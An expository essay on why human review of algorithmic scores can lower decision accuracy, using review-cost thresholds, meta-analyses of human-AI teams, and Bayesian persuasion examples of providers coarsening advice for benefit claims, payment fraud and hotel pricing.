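# When human review of algorithmic decisions makes outcomes less accurate

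## The setting: a score, a person with the final say, and a review that costs something

In algorithmic decision support, a computer program estimates something about a case, and a person who has seen the estimate decides the case. Banks use it for loan applications, hospitals for scans, courts for bail and welfare agencies for claims that may be improper. The person is there partly as a safeguard, because she may notice what the program missed and can answer for the decision, which software cannot do. The two together often do worse than one of them would alone, partly because of which cases the person chooses to check.

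In a benefits office, an algorithm reads each claim and estimates the probability that the claimant is not entitled to the money. That estimate, say 0.7, is the *score*. Scores are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that seven in ten claims scored 0.7 are ineligible. A caseworker, the *decision maker*, receives *advice*, which is whatever the office shows her of the score. It could be the number itself, a coloured flag, a yes or no, or nothing. The *provider* is the party that holds the score and chooses what to send her. She can pay or refuse the claim at once, or she can spend time *reviewing* it first by calling the employer, asking for bank statements or reading the file from the start.

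The caseworker's *posterior* is the probability she assigns to the claim being ineligible after she sees the advice and before any review. If she sees a calibrated score and knows nothing else about the claim, her posterior equals the score. If she sees only a red flag, it equals the share of red-flagged claims that are ineligible.

Her results can be compared with two benchmarks. The *algorithm-only benchmark* is the accuracy reached when the algorithm decides every case. The *human-only benchmark* is the accuracy she reaches without advice, when she can still review cases. *Gross accuracy* is the share of decisions that are correct, and *net value* is what remains after subtracting the effort spent on reviews. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a theoretical study of advice given before a review that takes effort, focuses on gross accuracy because outsiders usually judge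 a decision apart from the effort behind it, which they often cannot observe. The time a caseworker spends on a file matters to her, but not to a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses.

### When a review is worth its cost

Count a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and call the caseworker's posterior p. If she acts at once she picks the likelier answer, and she is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two numbers. If she reviews, she is right with probability q, and she pays c, which she measures in units of one correct decision. (A c of 0.12 means that about eight reviews cost her as much as one correct decision is worth.) Reviewing therefore brings her q − c, and she should review when

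q − c > max(p, 1 − p).

The inequality defines a band of posteriors centred on one half, from 1 − (q − c) to q − c, called the *review region*. With q at 0.95 and c at 0.12, it runs from 0.17 to 0.83. If q − c is below one half, the band is empty and she should never review anything. An *escalation rule* is any rule, written or habitual, that an office uses to decide which cases get a second look. The inequality is the escalation rule of someone who cares only about being right and the cost of checking.

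For simplicity, the rule treats q as a constant, which assumes that review is equally reliable for eligible and ineligible claims and at every score. Real reviewers' reliability varies, and a fact-checking experiment discussed later measures by how much.

An earlier version of the rule was developed for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, built on a result from his 1957 work that the machine should withhold its answer whenever its largest posterior probability falls below 1 − t. Here t is the cost of a rejection, on a scale where a correct answer costs 0 and an error costs 1. The rejected characters went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". Setting t equal to (1 − q) + c gives the caseworker's inequality, because the cost of sending a case to inspection is the inspector's error rate plus the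 cost of the inspection itself. In the benefits example t is 0.17. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, gave the two-class version.

Chow also showed that t is the number of errors avoided, on average, by rejecting one more case at the margin. A case at one half is as likely to be decided wrongly as rightly, so withholding an answer there removes half an error. A case at the edge of the band would go wrong with probability t, so rejecting it removes only 0.17 of an error, and rejection is no longer worthwhile. The rule also doesn't require a very detailed score. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, once a probability is known to exceed 0.8, it doesn't matter whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A decision maker can therefore lose some detail of the score without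 harm, provided they can still tell which side of each cut-off it falls on.

Chow's machine is an early case of *selective automation*, in which the algorithm decides some cases alone and a person gets the rest. An engineer sets t and the machine applies it. In the benefits office, the caseworker applies the rule herself, with her own c, to whatever the provider has shown her. The advice therefore both informs the decision and determines whether anyone looks further.

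### A floor set by the algorithm

Suppose the caseworker sees the exact score (*full disclosure*), reasons correctly from it, and considers a wrongful refusal as bad as a wrongful payment. Then her decisions are, on average, at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

At any score p, the algorithm picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The caseworker copies that answer unless she reviews the case, and she reviews only where q exceeds max(p, 1 − p) by more than c. Each review therefore raises expected accuracy by more than c, and accuracy on the other cases is unchanged, so her overall expected accuracy cannot be lower than the algorithm's. This holds even if she has private knowledge, because someone who reasons correctly lets it change her answer only where the change makes her more likely to be right.

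If a person advised by a calibrated score does worse than the score would have done alone, at least one of the guarantee's conditions has failed: the advice left out part of the score, she weighs the two kinds of error unequally, or she made a mistake in weighing the evidence.

Hidden information first. Say the office has 1,000 claims, of which 900 score 0.02 and 100 score 0.60, and it marks every one of them "low risk". Giving the same advice for different scores is *pooling*. The caseworker's posterior is now 0.078 for each claim, well outside her review region, so she pays them all and makes 78 mistakes on average. The algorithm alone would pay the 900 and refuse the 100, for 18 + 40 = 58 mistakes. With the exact scores in front of her, the caseworker would have reviewed the hundred doubtful claims and finished with 18 + 5 = 23. A red flag on those hundred would have served her just as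 well as the numbers. What hurt her was a label that put claims needing review together with claims that didn't. (A provider can have reasons of its own for such a label, which the next section takes up.)

When some errors matter more than others, a shortfall in accuracy may not be a fault. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a decision problem with an umbrella, assigning a loss of 100 to getting caught in the rain without one and a loss of 50 to carrying one on a dry day. If the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain, the average loss is 40 for leaving the umbrella at home and 30 for carrying it, so the sensible person carries it. If we count only correct calls, she is wrong on six such days in ten, while a program that named the likelier weather would be wrong on four. A caseworker who thinks it worse to refuse a family in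 need than to overpay a fraudster will look inaccurate in the same way, so we have to know which errors she was trying to avoid before calling her decisions poor.

Of the ways human review can make outcomes less accurate, experiments have most fully documented mistakes in weighing evidence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it was right and the person's first judgement was wrong, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong and their first judgement was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

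In about 21 of every hundred cases, correct advice contradicted the person, and in about 13, incorrect advice did. Always following the advice would have been right in 21 of those 34 cases, and never following it in 13. People were right in between 17 and 18, so the advice helped them, but always following it would have helped more. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone. Unequal weights could also explain some of the resistance to advice, though Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to people relying on advice too little overall and not telling good advice from bad well enough.

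They propose a different escalation rule, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the gain requires a good deal of extra labour.

A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even though both are based partly on the same facts. Suppose a physician starts from even odds and sees a blood test that makes illness four times as likely as health, a probability of 0.8. The AI's estimate is based on the same test and is also 0.8. The correct posterior is still 0.8, but if the physician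 treats the two as separate findings, she multiplies the odds to sixteen to one, or 0.94. The correct posterior falls inside the caseworker's review region of 0.17 to 0.83, but 0.94 falls outside it, so she acts without a review. She is right 80% of the time, and a review would have raised that to 95%. In Amin and colleagues' model, which has no review stage, a moderate overlap between the two sets of evidence is enough for a weak AI to leave people worse off than having no AI.

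### No such floor under the person's own accuracy

The last comparison, with the person alone, is less reassuring. Amin and colleagues restate a classical result from decision theory that an informative signal cannot lower the quality of decisions made by someone who updates her probabilities correctly and shares the aims by which others judge her. If such a caseworker's own information were fixed, the result would also guarantee that she decides at least as well with the score as alone. But she chooses how much effort to put into gathering information in each case, and a score changes that choice.

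Suppose half of all claims are ineligible, and keep q at 0.95 and c at 0.12. Without advice, she assigns every claim a 0.5 probability of being ineligible. Her expected payoff is 0.5 if she decides immediately and 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 if she reviews, so she reviews every claim and gets 95% of decisions right.

She now gets a calibrated algorithm that scores half of the claims 0.15 and the other half 0.85. Whichever score she sees, she can be right 85% of the time by following it. A review would raise that to 95%, but the gain of 0.10 is less than the review's cost of 0.12. So she reviews nothing, and her accuracy falls from the 95% she had without the algorithm to 85%. This happens even though she sees the exact score, makes no mistake in using it, and weighs both errors equally. The guarantee also holds, since she does exactly as well as the algorithm.

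Her net value has meanwhile risen from 0.83 to 0.85. In a thousand claims she makes 150 mistakes instead of 50, but she avoids review work that matters as much to her as 120 correct decisions. If 0.12 is a fair weight for staff time relative to the full effect of a wrong decision on a claimant, the office has gained and the complaint about accuracy is misplaced. But if it reflects only her own workload, claimants get a hundred fewer correct decisions so that she can do less work.

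Guo and colleagues define the value of a piece of information as how much it improves the best available decision. The score is worth 0.35 on that measure because it raises accuracy from 50% to 85%. A review is worth 0.45 to someone who knows nothing else but only 0.10 to someone who already has the score, who therefore has much less reason to do one.

The quality of the algorithm is then oddly related to the quality of the outcome. In the table, only the scores change.

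| Scores shown, in equal numbers | Claims reviewed | Gross accuracy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 95% | 0.83 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | All | 95% | 0.83 |
| 0.15 or 0.85 | None | 85% | 0.85 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | None | 90% | 0.90 |
| 0.03 or 0.97 | None | 97% | 0.97 |

When an office replaces an algorithm of 80% accuracy with one of 85%, final accuracy falls by ten percentage points and does not recover until the algorithm is about as good as a review. Net value in the table never falls as the algorithm improves, because the caseworker could always ignore the scores and carry on as before. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice lowers gross accuracy in their model, there is a path of steadily more informative advice along which accuracy first falls and then rises.

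The example depends quite heavily on the assumption that the fee for review is flat. Chen and colleagues instead base the fee on how much uncertainty the review removes, so someone who is already fairly sure pays less for the same check. They prove that under this pricing, when a case can be in only two states (eligible or not), advice never lowers gross accuracy, whatever the payoffs.

The numbers above show why, if uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory. A check that is right 95% of the time removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty from a posterior of 0.5, and about 0.40 bits from a posterior of 0.85. If the check costs 0.12 in the first case, it costs about 0.07 in the second, which is less than the 0.10 it gains. The caseworker would therefore keep reviewing, and accuracy would not drop to 85%.

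Which cost model is more realistic depends on the work. Much of the work of looking into a claim comes before the caseworker has learned anything, such as finding the file, logging into another agency's system, or waiting for somebody to pick up the phone. This is the *startup cost* of a review, and even a confident caseworker incurs all of it. Where startup costs dominate, the flat fee is more realistic, and a good score can displace a better review. Where checking comes in small steps, Chen and colleagues' result is more reassuring, although it fails once a case can be in three states, as a later section on a treatment decision shows.

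### How often combinations fall short

The broadest empirical evidence comes from two meta-analyses by the same three researchers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combinations performed much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

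The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this contrast using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

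Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. If so, the hotel-review result came from people's mistakes in weighing evidence. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the guarantee, since anyone who had always copied the AI would have scored 73%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the sample, so this evidence is directly relevant to the benefits office. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

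Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists, despite an earlier sign that it might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for, read and code experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20.

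The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because the rest came without a measurement of the AI working alone. Most studies therefore cannot show whether the combination beat the AI alone, only whether it beat the person alone. The experiments also vary so much that the average poorly predicts the result in any one office. The pooled measures mix accuracy with speed and quality, so neither figure is a net value in the sense used here. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures remain the more relevant evidence for credit and fraud scores.

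## A provider whose advice decides what gets reviewed

The benefits office that marked all 1,000 of its claims "low risk" ended up with 78 mistakes, where exact scores would have led to 23. Suppose an outside firm supplies the label, and the office blames the firm whenever the office refuses an eligible family, but never when it pays someone ineligible. With exact scores, the caseworker reviews the hundred doubtful claims, and because one review in twenty goes wrong, she refuses about two eligible families. With "low risk" on every claim, she refuses nobody. All 78 mistakes are then payments to ineligible people, for which the firm gets no blame, so the firm has a reason to prefer that label to exact scores.

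*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that sees a calibrated score and chooses what advice to send to a decision maker. The decision maker has the final say and can pay to open a review. The two share the losses from wrong decisions, so the provider also gains when a review catches an error, though only the decision maker pays for it.

In the model, review has a startup cost, so the decision-maker reviews a case only when her posterior lies between two thresholds. The provider's advice shifts that posterior, which makes the advice part of the escalation rule. A small change between the thresholds doesn't affect what she does, so the provider gains nothing by helping her distinguish 0.4 from 0.5 in that range. It may gain a lot, however, by moving a case from just outside the review region to just inside it. Yang finds that the advice that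 serves the provider best targets the thresholds and drops fine distinctions between scores.

The provider can end up giving the same advice for cases on opposite sides of the cutoff for immediate action. This cutoff is the posterior probability at which a person deciding without a review would change her answer, and it is one half if she minds both errors equally. The advice can also distort which cases she reviews. As a result, the person and the algorithm together can do worse than whichever of them would do better alone, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning.

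"Worse" could mean less accurate, or that the accuracy took too many resources to achieve. The two invented examples below treat these problems separately because they arise from different provider incentives and need different remedies. Both examples use a method from economics for working out what an interested party will choose to reveal.

### Persuading someone who reasons correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the method with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, but the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), but the law requires him to report the full result.

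If the prosecutor's investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets the most convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent three times in seven. Out of 100 defendants, that incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she works out that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the odds are even. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

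The judge's verdicts are right 70 times in 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without any investigation. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions, but the evidence has not made her verdicts more accurate.

Because the judge reasons correctly, the prosecutor faces one restriction, that her posteriors must average back to her starting belief. Here her posterior is 0 for four defendants in ten and 0.5 for the other six, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every set of posteriors that meets this restriction can be produced by some investigation. This makes the problem much easier, because one can ignore subpoenas and forensic tests and search directly for the posteriors that suit the prosecutor best.

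The search can be done on a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's posterior. The payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The graph's concave closure is the lowest curve that lies on or above it and never bends upwards. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is the best conviction rate the prosecutor can get. To achieve it, he should create the posteriors at the two ends of the rising line, 0 and 0.5.

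At one of those ends, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, apart from some special cases, the best signal leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions whenever it leaves her unsure of the truth. If the actions are "decide now" and "review", she is indifferent at the edges of the review region, and Yang's provider aims for the posteriors at those edges.

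Unlike the prosecutor, a provider of scores cannot find out the truth. The method still applies if one treats the score as the fact to be disclosed and lets the provider choose how precisely to disclose it. The posterior for each label is then the average score of the cases given that label. If half of all cases score 0.1 and half score 0.9, the provider can create posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75, or leave every case at 0.5, but it cannot create posteriors of 0 and 1. With more than two scores, a set of posteriors may be impossible even if it averages to the overall rate, because labels cannot separate cases more sharply than the scores do. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) characterises which sets of averages a signal can produce.

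Coarse labels are common in other settings too. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a school that may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, even when employers understand exactly what it is doing. Rayo and Segal showed earlier that a sender who commits in advance to what it will disclose generally does best by pooling, which means sending the same message for different cases. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) discusses their result as a precursor.

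### Hiding a good score to get every claim reviewed

In the first invented example, a firm's scores for benefit claims are 0.05 or 0.95, equally often. A wrong decision causes a loss of 1, split equally between the firm and the caseworker. A review always reveals the truth, but it causes the caseworker a loss of 0.1. If she decides without a review at a posterior of p, her expected loss is 0.5 × min(p, 1 − p), half the chance of being wrong. That exceeds 0.1 when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so this is her review region.

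| What the firm shows | Claims reviewed | Errors | Cost to the firm | Cost to the caseworker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | None | 5% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | All | None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Costs are averages per claim. The firm does not tell her the score. It could reveal part of it through labels that leave her inside the review region, but it has no reason to let her be sure of anything.

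In the previous section, an 85%-accurate score stopped the caseworker from reviewing. A provider that had to pay for errors would have withheld that score too. In this case, the outcome is perfectly accurate but costs twice as much as letting the algorithm decide everything. The combination therefore matches the better benchmark on gross accuracy but falls short of it on net value.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on who else is affected. The reviews prevent five errors per hundred claims at a cost of 10 units, or 2 units per error. If a wrong decision does more than 2 units of harm, including harm to the claimant, the firm's secrecy benefits the public, although the caseworker still does all the extra work.

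An operator that paid all the costs itself would choose differently. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an environmental AI system should hand cases to a person, sets out the rule for such an operator: compare the expected cost of letting the algorithm's answer stand with the cost of a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes, and choose the cheaper option. At either score, letting the answer stand costs 0.05 and a review costs 0.10, so the operator reviews nothing. An operator with a budget for reviews starts with the cases that have the largest expected saving and stops when no further case would save anything. The firm in the example ignores this comparison because someone else pays the 0.10. If it had to pay a little more than a quarter of each review's cost, it would show the exact score.

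The caseworker would also be better off if reviewing were harder. If a review cost 0.3, she would never review a claim, because even at a posterior of one half a review saves her only 0.25. Withholding the score would then no longer lead her to catch the firm's errors, so the firm would disclose it, and her average cost would drop from 0.10 to 0.025. Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, prove a similar result for certifiers, who rely partly on what applicants disclose and partly on their own tests. A certifier that cannot commit to how much it will test may receive less information from applicants, so it may prefer to commit to a test that is more costly or less accurate. In the benefits office, a firm promise not to review would have the same effect, if the firm believed it.

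### Paying for only one kind of error

The second example concerns payments that a bank has held as suspicious. A vendor scores each payment 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, and a clerk either releases the payment or blocks it. She can review it first, at a cost of 0.025, but her reviews are right only 80% of the time, for both frauds and honest payments. Every error costs her 0.5. The vendor also loses 0.5 when she releases a fraud, but nothing when she blocks an honest payment.

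Her expected loss from deciding at once is 0.5 × min(p, 1 − p), as before. Her expected loss from a review is 0.5 × 0.2 for the errors it leaves, plus the 0.025, for a total of 0.125. So she reviews when her posterior is between 0.25 and 0.75. Both of the vendor's scores, 0.1 and 0.9, are outside that range. If she saw them, she would block the 0.9s and release the 0.1s without review, and she would be right 90% of the time.

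The vendor's average loss at each posterior depends on what the reviewer does there. At 0.1 she releases the payment, and the vendor expects to lose 0.05. At 0.25 she is indifferent between releasing and reviewing. If she reviews, she releases one fraud in five by mistake, so the vendor expects to lose 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025. At 0.75 she is indifferent between reviewing and blocking at once. If she blocks, the vendor loses nothing. The example settles both ties in the vendor's favour, but without that assumption the vendor could aim slightly above each threshold and do almost as well. The vendor's best advice produces posteriors of exactly 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, for an average loss of 0.0125. Exact scores would give an average loss of 0.025.

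To do this with 1,600 payments, 800 at each score, the vendor uses two labels, each of which mixes scores from both sides of 0.5. It labels 650 of the payments that score 0.1 and 150 of those that score 0.9 "lower risk". It labels the remaining 150 that score 0.1 and 650 that score 0.9 "high risk". Of the 800 lower-risk payments, 65 + 135 = 200 are frauds, or one in four, compared with three in four of the 800 high-risk payments.

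| What the vendor shows | Payments reviewed | Frauds released | Honest payments blocked | Accuracy | Vendor's loss | Clerk's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 80 | 80 | 90% | 40 | 80 |
| Nothing | 1,600 | 160 | 160 | 80% | 80 | 200 |
| Its best two labels | 800 | 40 | 320 | 77.5% | 20 | 200 |

The first row is also the algorithm-only benchmark, because the clerk follows the score. The second row is the clerk without advice. She is less accurate with the vendor's labels than in either of these cases. Compared with exact scores, the labels halve the frauds released and quadruple the honest payments blocked.

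The clerk's loss is 200 with or without the labels. At each posterior the vendor has chosen, she would do equally well to review, so the labels leave her no better off than reviewing every payment without them. The judge gained nothing either, but was still right 70 times in 100, whereas the clerk becomes less accurate because she reviews less. Blocking the "high risk" payments without review saves her 800 review fees, which exactly offset the 40 extra errors.

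The clerk also reviews payments that she should release or block without review. A released fraud costs the two parties 1 in total, and a blocked honest payment costs them 0.5. Under the rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, a payment that scores 0.1 costs 0.1 on average if she releases it without review and 0.135 if she reviews it, because her reviews are often wrong. A payment that scores 0.9 costs 0.05 on average if she blocks it without review and 0.215 if she reviews it. An operator that bore all the costs would therefore review none of the 1,600.

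### What makes accuracy fall

The firm handling claims lost the same amount from every error, but the vendor handling payments lost more from some errors than from others. Whether accuracy can suffer depends on whether all errors cause the same loss.

If a provider loses equally from both kinds of error and pays nothing for reviews, it wants as many correct decisions as possible. It could send nothing, and the person would decide as she would alone. It could also send the exact score, which would make her at least as accurate as the algorithm if she reasons correctly and weighs both kinds of error equally. Since the provider would choose other advice only if it did at least as well as both options, gross accuracy cannot fall below that of the person or the algorithm alone, whichever is more accurate. Only net value can fall, when reviews cost more than they save.

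A provider that pays for one kind of error has the same two options but no reason to care how many decisions are right overall. When the clerk sees the vendor's two labels instead of exact scores, she blocks 240 more honest payments and releases 40 fewer frauds, and only the frauds affect what the vendor pays.

Yang finds that shifting liability toward the decision maker mitigates the distortions. In the payments example, this widens the clerk's review region, which runs from about 0.23 to 0.77 if each error costs her 0.8 instead of 0.5. The vendor must then put more frauds under "high risk" before she will block without looking, but accuracy rises only from 77.5% to about 78.4%. It stays below 80% as long as the vendor pays anything for released frauds, because a review that is wrong one time in five is useless at posteriors below 0.2 or above 0.8, however much the clerk has at stake. Cutting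 the vendor's stake doesn't help, because it shrinks the vendor's loss from every possible label in the same proportion.

Also charging the vendor for blocked honest payments works much better. If it pays 0.125 for each one, a quarter of what it pays for a released fraud, it pays 60 in total when it reports the two labels and 50 when it reports exact scores. No other set of labels would bring the total below 50, so the vendor discloses the exact scores and accuracy returns to 90%.

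In the claims example, giving the caseworker a larger share of the losses changes nothing as long as the firm still bears some of them. If she bears less than 0.2 of each loss, however, she never reviews, so the firm might as well show her the score. The total cost then falls to 0.05, and errors return to 5%. Which way liability should shift therefore depends on the distortion (the section on oversight laws compares other ways of dividing it). Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that aligning the two parties' preferences can make the sender communicate less.

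### If the price of review is flexible

In both examples, a review has a flat fee and fixed quality. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, let the receiver buy as much information as she likes, at a price proportional to the uncertainty it removes. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which she buys none. The sender can first tell her, at no cost, whatever she would have found out, and she takes the same actions.

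They show by example that with a fixed fee and fixed precision, the sender may want her to investigate. The startup cost therefore matters to Yang's result. But their proof also requires a sender who can reveal anything, including the truth. A vendor that holds only a score cannot tell the clerk what she would learn by phoning the customer, so even under flexible pricing it might want her to call.

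Cheaper review does not always help the reviewer either. Matysková and Montes find that a lower price of information never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions and the sender gains from persuasion, but it can hurt her when there are more actions. In one of their examples, the receiver reacts to evidence more strongly than the sender would like. As information gets cheaper for her, the sender tells her less, to keep her from investigating and then taking an extreme action. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) finds a similar effect when the sender pays for what it discloses. Cheaper verification leads the sender to withdraw public information, and the receivers' extra checks don't make up for the loss.

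### If the clerk knows something the vendor doesn't

The vendor's labels put the clerk exactly on the edges of her review region, so even a weak hint of her own can change her decision. She might, for example, have a feeling about the customer that is right 60% of the time. When a "lower risk" payment also feels honest, her estimated probability of fraud drops from 0.25 to 0.18 and she releases the payment without a review. When a "high risk" payment feels honest, her estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.67 and she reviews the payment instead of blocking it. Across the 1,600 payments, she now releases 152 frauds, up from 40. The vendor would have done better with exact scores, which would still have led to 80. Her accuracy, however, rises to 81%.

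A vendor could adjust its labels if it knew about the hint, but it could also learn to do so without that knowledge. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender whose receiver has an outside source of information that the sender can neither see nor control. The sender can learn what it needs about that source by varying its signals over many rounds and watching how the receiver's actions change in each state of the world. This requires the source to stay the same and the sender to find out the true state afterwards, such as which payments were frauds.

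The clerk also needs to know that three in four "high risk" payments are frauds, but she can't learn this from her own work because she blocks those payments without reviewing them. She depends on the vendor's documentation, customer complaints, or an audit. If the share fell to 0.74 and she found out, she would start reviewing all 800 of them.

### If she underweights the advice

People often give algorithmic advice less weight than it deserves. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) represents this with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the receiver updates her belief correctly and 0 means she ignores the signal. The sender doesn't know the number at first, but can learn it over repeated rounds while losing very little compared with a sender that knew it.

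Suppose the clerk moves her estimate only four-fifths of the way from 0.5 to the correct posterior. To convince her that a payment is 75% likely to be a fraud, the vendor now needs a label that is right about fraud 81% of the time. The vendor's best labels therefore become more informative, and accuracy rises to 80.6%, above the 77.5% of a clerk who reasons perfectly. If she moves only three-fifths of the way, even a score of 0.9 raises her estimate only to 0.74, so she reviews every payment whatever the vendor sends and is right 80% of the time. Her distrust protects her from slanted labels, but at that level it also prevents her from using exact scores to reach 90% accuracy.

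A clerk can also make the mistake of taking labels at face value. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* distinguishes naive from sophisticated readers of an algorithm's hints. A naive clerk who assumed that "lower risk" meant a score of 0.1 would release all 800 of those payments, including 200 frauds. Accuracy would fall to 75%, and the vendor would lose 100 instead of 20. The vendor's scheme depends on the clerk understanding how the vendor has mixed the labels.

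### If the vendor can change its mind

It also depends on the vendor keeping to its own rule. Once the vendor sees that a payment scores 0.1, it would rather label the payment "high risk", because the clerk will then block it and no fraud can get through. If nothing prevents this, the vendor gives every payment the same label, and the clerk, who can see why, ignores it. She reviews all 1,600 payments, and the vendor loses 80, twice what it would have lost by reporting the scores honestly.

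Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that binding commitments of this sort are fairly common, and their examples include a school's grading policy and a rating agency's procedure for scoring hospitals. Software seems a natural addition, since one program labels every case by the same rule. But a vendor can change a threshold overnight without telling the clerk, and an auditor who compared labels with scores would soon ask why 150 payments at 0.1 were marked "high risk". (With a finer range of scores the mixing would be easier to defend, because one label for everything above 0.4 also covers both sides of one half.)

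*Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) analyses an intermediate case, in which the sender announces its rule publicly, sees the result privately and can then misreport it at a cost. The paper gives conditions under which such a sender reveals everything, so a provider with less power to commit may disclose more. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication benefits the sender more than full commitment does, so 20 is the smallest loss the vendor could achieve. Providers without the power to commit may still slant their advice to get a person's attention, as one did with hotel room prices.

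## Hotel prices: recommendations slanted to get a manager's attention

A European company sells pricing software to hundreds of independent hotels. The software recommends a price for every room type on every future night, and the hotel's manager decides whether to charge it. The company and the hotels want much the same thing, because hotels pay a fixed fee and the company wins new customers by advertising how much revenue has grown at the hotels it advises. Yet Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimate that the company exaggerates its recommended price changes by about a fifth, and that the hotels would price better if the software set the prices itself.

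### A conflict over how often to look

The hotels in the study are family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and pricing takes up a small part of the manager's week. When she logs in, she sees each room's current price next to the recommended one. She can leave the price alone, accept the recommendation with one click, or open another screen and type in her own price. Even accepting takes some initial effort, as it does for the caseworker, because she has to consider whether she knows of any reason against the new price.

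Garcia and colleagues model the best price change as the sum of three parts. The algorithm has access to the first. The manager recalls the second once she thinks about the room (their example is that the hotel's chef is on leave), and the third takes her more work to find out. If she makes the effort to think about the room, she learns the second part and can copy the recommendation. If she also does the extra work, she learns the third part and can set any price. The hotel's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and the best one, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

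The company and the manager both lose from a bad price, but only the manager has to put in the effort of reconsidering it. She therefore reconsiders a room's price only when the improvement is worth her effort, while the company would like her to do so whenever it would improve the price at all.

Suppose a room is priced at €100, the algorithm's data point to €110, and the manager knows nothing that would change this. Leaving the price alone causes a loss of 10² = 100 units. She is busy, and reconsidering the price would take 120 units of effort. If the company recommends €110, accepting would save her only 100 units, so she leaves the price at €100.

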